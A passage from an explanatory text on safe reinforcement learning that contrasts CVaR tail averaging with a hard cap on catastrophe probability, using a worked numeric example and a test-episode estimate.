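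A tail average works differently because it lets milder losses offset a catastrophic one. Suppose the worst 5% of one policy's episodes all return −70. A second policy returns −10 in its worst 5%, except that one in a million of all its episodes returns −1,000,000. At α = 0.05, that rare episode lowers the second policy's CVaR by about 20, to −30, so an agent maximising CVaR would choose the second policy. If the loss of a million represents a death, Christiano's formulation would rule that policy out.

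If every available policy carries some risk, ranking policies by the probability of catastrophe alone ignores how bad each catastrophe would be and how much reward the safer policy gives up. Testing also cannot confirm that the probability is exactly zero. To be 95% confident that the chance of any catastrophe during deployment is at most 5%, a tester would need about 60 test episodes without a catastrophe for every episode of deployment. In practice, a designer can set a very low cap on the probability of catastrophe, check it with accelerated tests, and use the tail average for losses that people are willing to trade against each other.
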